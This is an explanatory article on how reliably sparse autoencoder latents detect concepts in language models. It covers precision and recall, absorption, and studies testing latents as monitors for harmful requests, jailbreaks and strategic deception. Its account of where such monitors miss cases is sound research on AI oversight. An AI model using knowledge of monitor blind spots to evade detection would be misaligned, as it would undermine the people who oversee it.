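# How Reliably Sparse Autoencoder Features Detect Concepts, and What Can Be Known Without Labels

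## What it means for a sparse dictionary to detect a concept

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can recognise. Each part is a *latent*, a unit that stays off for most inputs and switches on for a few. In an SAE that Anthropic trained on its model Claude 3 Sonnet, one latent switches on for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and another for errors in computer code. The method descends from sparse dictionary learning, which neuroscientists and signal-processing researchers developed in the 1990s to describe a signal, such as an image, as the sum of a few entries from a large dictionary.

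Latents appeal to people who want to monitor AI systems partly because one that fires on harmful requests could be used to detect them. But such a latent can also fire on harmless requests or miss harmful ones. Researchers usually study a latent by reading the texts that activate it, which reveals false positives but not missed cases.

### Activations, features and superposition

A language model turns every token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers and revises that list at each layer. The list at a given layer is the token's *activation*, a vector $x$ with $d$ entries. In most models, $d$ is at most a few thousand. SAE researchers often take the activation from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

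A *concept*, in what follows, is a property of an input that a person can name, such as "starts with S" or "mentions a London borough". The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents a concept by a fixed direction in activation space. That direction is the *feature*. As Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, put it, several features present at once simply add up:

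$$x \approx \sum_i a_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $a_i$ is how strongly the feature is present. Projecting $x$ onto $v_i$ gives a rough estimate of $a_i$.

The hypothesis has a strong form, that all concepts have such directions, and a weak form, that some do. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) find good support only for the weak form. Simple linear classifiers recover many concepts from activations, and adding a single direction to an activation can change a model's behaviour in the expected way. But some concepts, such as the days of the week, lie around a circle in a two-dimensional plane. A latent matches these concepts poorly because it reads only one direction.

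At most $d$ directions in a $d$-dimensional space can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but the number that can be almost perpendicular grows exponentially with $d$. The superposition hypothesis is that networks use almost perpendicular directions to store far more features than they have dimensions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) notes that a language model must represent more than fifty thousand tokens, as well as abstract concepts, in a few thousand dimensions.

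Storing more features than there are dimensions, which is called superposition, causes interference, because one active feature looks like slight activity in many others. Elhage and colleagues showed when networks do it anyway by training small ones to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five in a pentagon. Rarely active features interfere less because they are seldom active together. For large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress, since single neurons can respond to several unrelated things for other reasons too. Either way, nobody can read concepts off the neurons one by one, so some method has to find the directions that represent them.

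### How the autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns the activation into a longer list of latent values $z$, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the activation from that list. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

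The $b$ terms are learned offsets, and $\sigma$ is an activation rule that sets most entries of $z$ to zero. Row $j$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ helps determine whether latent $j$ fires, and column $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction the latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires. Even if a latent has the right decoder direction for a concept, its encoder may leave it off on some inputs containing that concept.

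Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises the sum of the latent values, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Designers want to limit the number of active latents per input, whose average is known as L0, but a count provides no useful gradient for training, so they penalise the sum instead. They also have to fix the length of the decoder directions or include it in the penalty. Otherwise, training could lower the loss by shrinking every latent value and lengthening the directions to compensate, without activating fewer latents.

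The training loss of a sparse autoencoder has a reconstruction term and a sparsity term, and neither measures how well a latent detects a concept. If a latent fails to activate on a tenth of the inputs where its concept occurs, the loss goes up only if reconstruction gets worse or other latents must be more active to compensate.

Four activation rules are common. Write $a_j$ for the encoder's raw score for latent $j$, before the rule applies:

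- ReLU keeps $a_j$ if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero.
- JumpReLU keeps $a_j$ if it exceeds a threshold $\tau_j$, which the SAE learns separately for each latent.
- TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores on each input and zeroes the rest, which makes the second loss term unnecessary.
- BatchTopK keeps the $Bk$ highest scores across a batch of $B$ inputs, so that, as *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains, complex inputs can have more active latents than simple ones. In use, one fixed threshold replaces the competition.

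Under ReLU and JumpReLU, whether a latent fires depends only on its own score. Under TopK, it also depends on the scores of the other latents, so a score that is high enough on one input may be too low on another. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show in *Projecting Assumptions* that these activation functions also make different assumptions about concepts. ReLU and JumpReLU suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate from everything else, while TopK suits concepts that differ by angle and all take up the same number of dimensions. In their experiments, SAEs failed to recover concepts that violated these assumptions.

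*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on activations from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Up to 35% of the variance was therefore unexplained, and a concept whose direction lies mainly in that unexplained part has no latent to detect it.

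### How a latent gets its name

Training produces latents without labels. To name one, a researcher runs the SAE over a large body of text, collects the passages where the latent fires most strongly, and looks for what they share. Templeton and colleagues display passages from the top 20. When there are millions of latents, a language model has to read the passages instead. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026), the model is given ten documents and writes a description of at most twenty words. The documents span the latent's range of activation, including some where it is inactive, and the tokens where it fires are marked. The model then predicts from the description alone how strongly each of fifty documents activates the latent. The description's score is the agreement between the predicted and actual activations.

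Such descriptions can be too narrow or too broad. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that descriptions based only on the strongest examples are too narrow and miss weaker activations. Gao and colleagues worry more about descriptions that are too broad. They cite a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the description "stop" still scores highly.

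A more basic limit is that the passages were selected because the latent fired on them. Reading them can show whether the concept is present when the latent fires, but it cannot reveal texts that contain the concept and do not activate the latent. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a "harmful request" latent. Even if every text that activates it is a harmful request, it may not fire on all harmful requests.

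Templeton and colleagues found the same asymmetry. They had a language model grade about a thousand activations of each of four latents against the proposed interpretation, and nearly all the strong activations matched it. They reported having no rigorous, scalable way to test the converse, whether a latent fires reliably on text that fits its interpretation. As a basic check, they fed in the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge latent fired strongly each time. This is reassuring for the most central examples of the concept but provides little evidence about passing or indirect mentions.

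*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) describes a protein-model latent for the amino acid histidine in a particular three-residue motif. In proteins containing the motif, the latent fired on no histidine outside it, but it found only 9 of the 23 motifs in the data. The latent still passed the paper's interpretability test, in which a language model sees four places where a latent fires and one where it does not, and must pick the odd one out. That test does not penalise the latent for the 14 motifs it missed.

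### Precision, recall, prevalence and sensitivity

Let $C = 1$ mean that the concept is present in an input, and $z_j > 0$ that latent $j$ fires on it. Then:

$$\text{precision} = P(C = 1 \mid z_j > 0)$$

$$\text{recall} = P(z_j > 0 \mid C = 1)$$

$$\text{prevalence} = P(C = 1)$$

Recall is the detection rate, and one minus recall is the share of false negatives. *Sensitivity* has a special meaning in this literature, which comes from Tian and colleagues:

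$$\text{sensitivity} = P(z_j(x') > 0), \quad x' \text{ drawn from texts similar to those that already activate latent } j$$

In medicine, sensitivity is a synonym for recall, but here the two can differ widely. For example, a latent might fire on Camden and Hackney but never on Croydon. Texts similar to its activating examples will mention Camden and Hackney, so it will fire on them and its sensitivity will be high, but its recall for "mentions a London borough" may be poor.

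Papers also differ in how they use other terms. Templeton and colleagues use "specificity" for roughly what is called precision here, and "sensitivity" for firing on text that matches the proposed interpretation, which is closer to recall. Gao and colleagues apply precision and recall to the description instead of the latent, which swaps the two measures. As *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) explains, a description's precision is the share of matching tokens that activate the latent, and its recall is the share of activations that the description covers. A broad description with "good recall but poor precision" therefore corresponds to a latent with good precision and poor recall for the concept described.

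"Fires" also needs a definition. Jedryszek and Crook count a latent as firing only when its activation reaches 0.6 of its maximum, and raising that threshold can lower recall but cannot raise it. Dugan and colleagues take the latent's highest activation over all the tokens of a document, so it fires on the document if it fires on any one token.

Suppose a concept appears in 100 of 10,000 inputs, and a latent fires on 63 of them, 60 of which contain the concept.

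| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent fires | 60 | 3 | 63 |
| Latent silent | 40 | 9,897 | 9,937 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Precision is 60/63, about 95%, and recall is 60/100, or 60%. Anyone who reads the 63 inputs in the top row will find three mistakes and reasonably conclude that the latent is well named. The 40 misses are among 9,937 silent inputs, about one in 248, so a reader who checks 20 of those at random has a 92% chance of seeing no misses. Automatic scoring checks more inputs. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* used 100 activating and 100 non-activating examples per latent, but 100 silent inputs drawn at random from this table would contain only 0.4 misses on average.

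Nor does the top row constrain the bottom one. If the concept were present in 600 inputs and the latent fired on the same 63, precision would still be 95% and recall would be 10%. The definitions tie the quantities together:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{precision} \times P(z_j > 0)}{\text{prevalence}}$$

We can measure the firing rate $P(z_j > 0)$ without labels, and we can estimate precision reasonably well by labeling a modest number of inputs on which the feature fires. Prevalence is harder to estimate because it also depends on the inputs on which the feature doesn't fire.

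### Three readings of "the SAE detects the concept"

On the main-latent reading used so far, the SAE detects a concept in an input if the one latent that stands for the concept fires. To choose that latent, Gao and colleagues tried every latent as a one-variable classifier on each of 61 labelled datasets and kept the best one for each. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that works directly on the activations, and picked the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. Both methods need labels, without which the choice depends on the latent's name.

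On the set reading it is enough that any latent from a chosen set $S$ fires:

$$\text{recall}(S) = P(\text{some latent in } S \text{ fires} \mid C = 1)$$

Adding latents can never lower this number, and including every latent would bring it close to 100% for any concept, so it means little without the precision of the set as a whole. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a small network that plays a rule-guessing game by sorting shapes into four buckets. For each bucket, they collected the latents with a precision of at least 80%. Each set caught every decision to choose its bucket, but the sets' average precision was only 51%. This can happen because latents can share their correct firings while each adds false ones of its own. For example, two latents that are right on the same 40 inputs and wrong on 10 different ones each have a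 precision of 80%, but together they fire on 60 inputs, which lowers their combined precision to 67%.

Under the classifier reading, a concept counts as detected if a classifier trained on the values of several latents identifies it correctly. Chanin and colleagues did this with up to 15 latents, and Dugan and colleagues with latents from four layers at once. A classifier can succeed even if no latent stands for the concept, by combining several that are only correlated with it. Success therefore shows that the latents jointly retain the information, but not that a person watching one latent would have noticed the concept.

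The readings can disagree about a single word. Chanin and colleagues found a "starts with S" latent in an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B model that does not activate on "short", because a latent specific to that word carries the "starts with S" direction instead. They call this absorption. On the main-latent reading, the SAE misses the concept in "short". If the set of latents includes the "short" latent, the SAE detects the concept, and a classifier with access to both latents can also get the word right.

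A dictionary can miss a concept because the network doesn't represent it on that input, because the dictionary has no latent for it, or because the latent exists but doesn't fire. Recall alone doesn't distinguish these cases. The miss on "short" is the third kind. The linear probe gives the right answer and the model can spell the word, so the network does represent the concept. The dictionary also has a latent for it, but that latent doesn't fire on this word.

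### Why labels are often missing

Computing recall requires inputs labeled as containing the concept, whether or not the latent fired on them. These labels are easy to get for first letters, but nobody has them for many of the concepts that make SAEs interesting.

Sometimes the concept itself comes from the dictionary. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, distinguish tasks where a known concept is the input ("does this text mention dogs?") from tasks where the concept is the output ("what predicts clicks on a headline?"), and argue that SAEs are most useful for the latter. One such search produced the concept of headlines that mention being surprised or shocked. People can then label new texts for surprise, but that name was based on the texts on which the latent fired. If the latent does not fire on a text they have labelled as surprise,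 it may have missed the concept, or the name may be too broad. Templeton and colleagues' code-error latent fires on a misspelt variable in three programming languages and on division by zero, but not on a typo in English prose. They suspect that many other latents cover other kinds of error, so when this one does not fire on a bug, it is unclear whether it has missed its concept.

Measuring recall for rare concepts requires a very large random sample. If a concept appears in one of every 100,000 inputs, a sample needs ten million inputs to yield about 100 positives, and a recall estimate from 100 positives still has a margin of error of up to ten percentage points either way. Keyword searches and artificial examples take less work, but they supply the cases that the searcher already had in mind. Templeton and colleagues say they could not measure sensitivity properly partly because it is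 hard to generate text about a concept without bias.

For some concepts, people disagree about what counts as an example. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. A model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice may be deceiving her, or it may only be giving a reflexive response. A model that lies in a fictional scenario where lying is expected may only be playing a part. A prompt can also change what a model treats as true, so a statement that contradicts its other answers can be honest in context.

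Disputes over what counts as an instance of a concept change the denominator of recall. Suppose a latent fires on 60 of the 100 transcripts that one labeller calls deceptive. A stricter labeller accepts only 50 of those 100, and the latent fired on 45 of the 50. Its recall is 60% by the first standard and 90% by the second.

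## Detection rates measured where labels exist

First letters are easy to label, and a language model can usually identify them, so they make a clean test of whether a latent fires whenever its concept is present.

### First letters

Chanin and colleagues ran this test on Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. They used the SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Each prompt contained a few words with their first letters and then a new word, and the researchers recorded the activation at the new word's token. They trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the words and scored both the probes and the latents on the other 20%.

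The main latent for each letter was the one closest in encoder direction to the probe. It was usually easy to pick, because one latent, or at most a couple, was much closer than the rest. A second method of finding the best single latent gave similar results.

The score was F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Scores varied widely between dictionaries, but no SAE matched the probe. In one layer-3 dictionary with an L0 of 59, the latent for "starts with S" had an F1 of 0.81. Since precision cannot exceed 1, recall must be at least $F_1/(2-F_1)$, or 68%, so the latent misses at most about a third of the S words. F1 alone doesn't determine the exact share.

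The kind of error depended on L0, the number of latents active per token. The first-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall when L0 was low, and the reverse when it was high. F1 peaked between these extremes, at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The results also varied by letter, and Chanin and colleagues warn against treating any one L0 as optimal.

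Anyone who judges latents only by the texts they fire on will tend to favour very sparse dictionaries, whose latents miss the most instances of the concepts they are meant to detect.

Many of these misses are like the one on "short", where the latent exists but does not activate. The next section explains how this happens.

### A hundred and thirteen classification tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of concepts than first letters in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They assembled 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a New York address is in Manhattan and whether one sentence follows logically from another. They took activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text and again used Gemma Scope dictionaries.

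For each task, they picked the $k$ latents whose average value differed most between positive and negative training examples, then trained a classifier on those latents. In the main experiments $k$ was 16 or 128, so these experiments test what many latents retain together. Results improved with more latents and with a higher L0, but dictionary size mattered little.

The comparison tests whether a practitioner would get better results on test data by adding SAE classifiers to five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network. For each task, the practitioner uses whichever method scores best on validation data. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE classifier scored best on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance was slightly lower than with the five ordinary methods alone.

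Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to do better in harder conditions, where a small set of meaningful latents might keep a classifier from fitting noise. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAEs had no average advantage in any of these conditions.

They also changed the test data on eight tasks, for example by translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. On the changed data, the SAE classifiers often did worse than logistic regression. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". The dictionary had a latent described as "mentions of living rooms", but the eight latents the method picked also included one for objects and materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the latent a language model judged most relevant raised the score on the changed texts by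 0.024.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong baseline for comparison.

The scores in this study are AUCs. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It does not determine recall. For a detector that either fires or stays silent,

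$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \text{recall} - \text{false alarm rate}\big)$$

The latent in the previous section's worked example fired on 60 of 100 positives and 3 of 9,900 negatives, which gives an AUC of 0.80. A detector that fires on all 100 positives and 3,960 of the negatives has the same AUC. Anyone building a monitor would need to know which of the two they had, and they couldn't tell from the AUC alone.

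AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues published in 2025, takes concepts from the descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, uses a language model to write texts with and without each concept, and tests whether the described latent separates the two sets. The latents did much worse than a simple supervised direction, the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. The SAE came much closer when the researchers used labels instead of descriptions to choose the latent, so the latent whose description matched a concept was often not the one that best detected it.

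### Harmful requests

Harmful intent is closer to what a safety monitor would have to detect. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test on prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, text meant to make a model comply. The team also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as ones that asked only for the number of words in a harmful text.

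The training set had 4,046 examples. Another 3,850 examples came from different datasets and included jailbreaks and harmless rewrites that the training set lacked, such as a request to repeat the text in capitals.

A linear probe was nearly perfect at separating harmful requests from harmless ones on both sets. The best single latent was much worse and could not fit even the training examples, so overfitting cannot explain the failure. The team had labels and could choose any latent, but found none that separated the two kinds of request.

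The original dictionaries had not been trained on real chats, so the team fine-tuned them on some real chats. This improved the best single latent, which came close to the probe in some cases, but overall fine-tuning closed only about half the gap between the latent and the probe.

Part of the problem is that the SAE's reconstruction loses some of the relevant information, since a probe given only the reconstruction did significantly worse on the new examples than one given the original activations. It is also unclear whether the network has a single feature for harmful intent. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may be combining many concepts, in which case there is no single direction for a latent to represent.

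Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, argues in *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection* that tests like these may be unfair to SAEs, because most of them use well-defined tasks, good labels and test data much like the training data, whereas real deployments are messier. That describes many benchmark tasks fairly well, but the DeepMind team designed its test around unfamiliar data, and Kantamneni and colleagues tried both unfamiliar data and bad labels. In both studies, SAE classifiers performed worse on unfamiliar data.

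### Firing on a token or on a document

The DeepMind team mostly used a latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, so firing on any one token was enough. In first-letter tests, the latent has to fire on a particular token, because the whole concept is in that token. Recall figures from the two kinds of test are therefore not comparable.

In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored every token of a text or image by how far it pointed along a concept's direction. They worked mostly with directions trained on labels, not with SAE latents. On a dataset of annotated surfaces and materials, only about 40% of a concept's tokens scored above 98% of the tokens from images without the concept, even in the best layer. Yet most images that contained the concept had at least one concept token that scored this high.

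This suggests reporting the concept if any token scores very high. On COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, this rule reached an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.67 for averaging over tokens and 0.69 for asking the model directly. On short texts labelled for emotion, the rule reached 0.45, compared with 0.35 for the best alternative.

Usually, only the top 5–10% of the tokens where a concept occurs exceeded the best threshold. A detector can therefore miss nine-tenths of these tokens and still be the best available for determining whether the concept occurs somewhere in the input.

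How reliably a latent detects a concept in a document depends on how often the concept comes up there. Suppose a latent fires on each of a concept's tokens with 7.5% probability, independently of the others. It will detect the concept in 96% of documents that have 40 such tokens, but in 7.5% of documents that have one. Real tokens are not independent, so these figures are illustrative. Still, a latent that looks dependable on texts about a subject may miss most passing mentions of it.

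Goldberg and colleagues found that the threshold mattered less for SAE latents. The any-token rule still did about as well as the alternatives, and letting more or fewer tokens through changed little. They suggest that SAE training already removes many of the weak activations.

### How choosing the best latent inflates its score

Most of these tests use labels to choose the latent as well as to score it. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will score well by chance.

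Part of this is luck. If 73,728 latents each classified 100 examples at random and independently, with half the examples positive, the best one would probably get about 71 right. Testing it on 100 new examples would expose this kind of luck, because it would then get only about 50 right.

Another part remains when tested on fresh examples. Texts about the same subject tend to have activations that lie close together, so among many random directions in activation space, a few will separate those texts from others. A latent along such a direction carries information about the concept, but it could have arisen without the SAE learning anything.

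Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this effect by training SAEs with some parts held at or near random values. In one version the decoder directions were fixed, in another they could move only slightly, and in a third the encoder directions were fixed, so training could adjust only the decoder and the thresholds at which latents fired. They then picked the best single latent for each concept in a set covering professions, product reviews, languages, programming languages and news topics.

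The table gives the accuracy of that latent for one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Dictionary | Layer 12 | Layer 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Random decoder, fixed | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder, slight movement | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Random encoder, fixed | 0.64 | 0.72 |

The random encoder is the most informative comparison for detection because the encoder determines when a latent fires. Its margin over guessing was more than 60% of the trained SAE's at layer 12 and nearly three-quarters at layer 19.

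Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they say their baselines match trained SAEs. In the single-latent test, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons, so training does help. But most of the margin over 0.50 was available without learned detectors, so a score of 0.72 is weaker evidence of a learned concept than a comparison with 0.50 suggests. The score is also not very good, since even after selection, the winning latent at layer 12 was wrong more than a quarter of the time.

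One remedy is to subtract the score an untrained SAE would get. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this for two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on the models' outputs and compared the latents with human annotations from two datasets. One dataset marks 312 attributes of birds, such as belly pattern, and the other lists the objects in everyday photographs.

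They matched each annotation to its best single latent by F1, and to a group of up to three. They build a group by starting with the latent that best fits the annotation, setting aside the images on which it fires, and searching for another latent to cover the remaining positives. They stop when adding a latent no longer improves F1. The best groups generally came from favouring precision over recall at each step, which makes sense because adding latents can recover missed positives but cannot remove false ones.

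Groups of latents consistently scored higher than single latents. After subtracting the untrained score, though, every type of SAE still scored well below a linear probe trained for each attribute. Larger dictionaries also raised the untrained score, so part of their apparent improvement in coverage comes from having more latents to choose from.

A latent could still match an attribute by detecting something that often accompanies it. If spotted breasts are common in one species, a latent for that species will match "spotted breast" fairly well. So Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one attribute at a time, such as making a plain breast spotted while keeping the bird, pose and background the same. They then checked whether the latents matched to "spotted" switched on and those matched to "plain" switched off.

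Trained SAEs passed this test to some degree, and untrained ones scored close to zero. For the TopK dictionaries on birds, the match with the annotations kept improving as the dictionary grew to 2,048 latents, but the response to the edits peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. Beyond that peak, the latents selected using the labels were increasingly ones that correlated with an attribute but did not respond to it.

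### Why many latents can succeed where each one fails

In the DeepMind test, no single latent separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but a classifier with about twenty latents fitted the training data. Five latents closed most of the gap to the linear probe.

Suppose, for example, that one latent fires on mentions of weapons and another on requests for instructions. Neither detects harmful intent, since history essays mention weapons and cooks ask for instructions. A classifier that requires both might do well on a dataset where most harmful prompts ask how to make weapons, but it would miss a request for help with blackmail.

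The real classifiers had a similar weakness. They were nearly perfect on new prompts of the kind they had trained on. Contrary to what Smith and colleagues had expected, the classifiers did distinctly worse on prompts from other sources with unfamiliar jailbreaks, while the linear probe still performed well.

In the comments on their report, interpretability researcher Sam Marks disputed what this result means. He argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts people understand, a classifier built on a few of its latents might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. The experiment would then test whether classifiers do better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and would reveal little about the quality of the latents. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small shortfall would have been fine, but a large gap suggested that the SAE had not found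 the right concepts.

Marks has a point about the classifiers that use many latents. The argument is a weaker defense of single latents, because someone who monitors one latent for harmful requests needs it to activate on those requests, regardless of why it fails to.

An SAE that preserves more information does not necessarily have better individual detectors. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) added a term to the training loss that rewards agreement between linear predictions made from the SAE's reconstruction and those made from the original activations. On GPT-2 small, this cut the disagreement by about 11% without making the reconstruction worse.

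Deshpande then trained one such SAE and an ordinary one on another small model, Pythia-160M, and built five-latent classifiers for 60 families of concepts. The new SAE's average AUC was 0.004 lower. A difference this small between two SAEs is no reason to prefer the ordinary one, but there was no sign that preserving more information had concentrated concepts in fewer latents.

### Discovery instead of detection

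Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs detect known concepts poorly and argue that they should instead be used to find unknown ones. Someone who can name a concept can usually collect examples of it and train a probe directly, so an SAE adds little. When nobody knows which concept matters, there are no examples to collect, but a list of latents can suggest candidates.

The DeepMind team's experience fits this view. Their harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, and the latents revealed accidental formatting differences, such as a tendency to end in brackets, that a probe could have used to separate the prompts without detecting harm. The team corrected the data. They say they could plausibly have found these differences without an SAE, and Kantamneni and colleagues did find similar faults in datasets with simpler tools, so SAEs are one way to find such faults but not obviously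 the best.

Discovery tolerates misses better than detection does. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 headlines, 100 express surprise. Readers click on 6% of the surprising headlines and 4% of the others. A latent fires on 60 of the surprising ones, chosen at random, and on nothing else. The click rate is 1.9 percentage points higher for headlines where the latent fires than for the rest, compared with a true gap of 2 points. A search for what predicts clicks would still find surprise, even though the latent misses 40% of the surprising headlines.

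But latents do not usually miss at random. Suppose the 40 missed headlines express only mild surprise, and readers click on them no more than on ordinary ones. The true gap for surprise as a whole is then 1.2 points, but the latent still gives a gap of 2. That gap is real for strong surprise, but the researcher is likely to report it for surprise in general. To notice the error, someone would have to label headlines on which the latent did not activate.

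A concept with no latent never appears on the list. If a search through an SAE for dangerous concepts finds nothing, the model may have no such concepts or the SAE may have missed them, and the argument for discovery provides no way to tell which.

Some uses fall between discovery and detection. Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in overseeing models when no available data isolates the thing of concern. His example is a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies and has come to rely on gender. A researcher who suspects this but has no labelled examples of gender can't train a probe, but can look for latents related to gender and remove them. If those latents don't activate on some biographies, the classifier can still use gender there, and the researcher has no labels to check whether it does.

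## Splitting and absorption: how a general latent comes to miss specific cases

### Splitting

In a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found two latents for the letter L. One fires on tokens that start with a lower-case l and the other on tokens that start with a capital. This is an example of splitting, in which several latents divide one concept into parts that a person can recognise.

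Someone who uses only the lower-case latent to detect "starts with L" will miss the capitalised words. The fix is to count the concept as present if either latent fires. This catches the cases that each latent misses alone, and it loses little precision because both fire on L words.

Chanin and colleagues look for splits with a k-sparse probe, a linear classifier that may use only $k$ latents. They train a probe on all the latents with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero, then keep the $k$ latents with the largest weights and train a new probe on those. If one more latent raises F1 by more than 0.03, they count it as part of a split. For L, the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08 and later ones added less than 0.01 each. For N, which had no split, every increase was below 0.01. Any cutoff from 0.01 to 0.05 therefore works about as well here. By this test, splits were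 more common in sparser dictionaries.

Some concepts break into many more pieces. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, study features that fill several dimensions instead of lying along one direction. The months are an example, since their activations in the language model Mistral-7B form a ring. Suppose a feature fills $m$ dimensions, the SAE may use only $k < m$ latents for it at a time, and the reconstruction of an activation of length $t$ may be off by at most $\varepsilon$. Provided the feature really varies in all $m$ dimensions, the number of latents $N$ that the dictionary needs satisfies

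$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(m-k)/k}$$

where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. For a ring in a plane, with one latent at a time, the exponent is 1, so halving the permitted error doubles the bound.

Two perpendicular directions can describe a plane if both can be active at once, but adding more directions still lowers the L1 penalty. Representing an activation of length 1 that lies halfway between the two adds 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41 to the penalty, compared with 1 for a single latent pointing straight at it. Dalili and Mahdavi identified 77 latents in a Mistral-7B dictionary that respond to the names of months. The 12 that contributed most to the representation of months accounted for only 28% of the set's activity on those names.

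### Why sparsity rewards absorption

In absorption, a more specific latent fires in place of the general one. Absorption is harder to notice than splitting because the general latent still fires on most cases of its concept.

The same preference for a latent that points straight at the input explains absorption. Let the parent feature, "starts with S", and the child feature, "short", have perpendicular unit directions $p$ and $c$. The child never occurs without the parent. An input with only the parent has activation $p$, and an input with both has activation $p + c$.

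A faithful dictionary has one latent along $p$ and one along $c$. On the activation $p + c$, both fire with a value of 1, so the L1 sum is 2 and two latents are active. Now turn the child latent until it points along $p + c$. Decoder directions have length 1, so its new direction is $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$, and it can reconstruct the input by itself:

$$\sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{p + c}{\sqrt{2}} = p + c$$

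The L1 sum falls to $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, with only one latent active, and reconstruction is still perfect. Inputs with only the parent are unaffected. The change would hurt only inputs with the child alone, and there are none. The dictionary with absorption therefore has the lower loss, however small the sparsity penalty is.

TopK dictionaries have no L1 penalty, but Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, point out that they have the same incentive. If one active latent can replace two, the SAE can use the freed place in its active budget to reconstruct something else.

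Training can also move gradually from the faithful dictionary to the absorbed one. Chanin and colleagues let a fraction $\delta$ of the parent's direction move into the child latent while the parent latent weakens to match. They prove that reconstruction stays perfect throughout and that the L1 penalty on inputs with both features is $2 - \delta$, which falls as $\delta$ increases. Their proof does not fix the length of the decoder directions. If each direction has length 1, the penalty is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, which also falls as $\delta$ increases but reaches 1.41 instead of 1 at $\delta = 1$.

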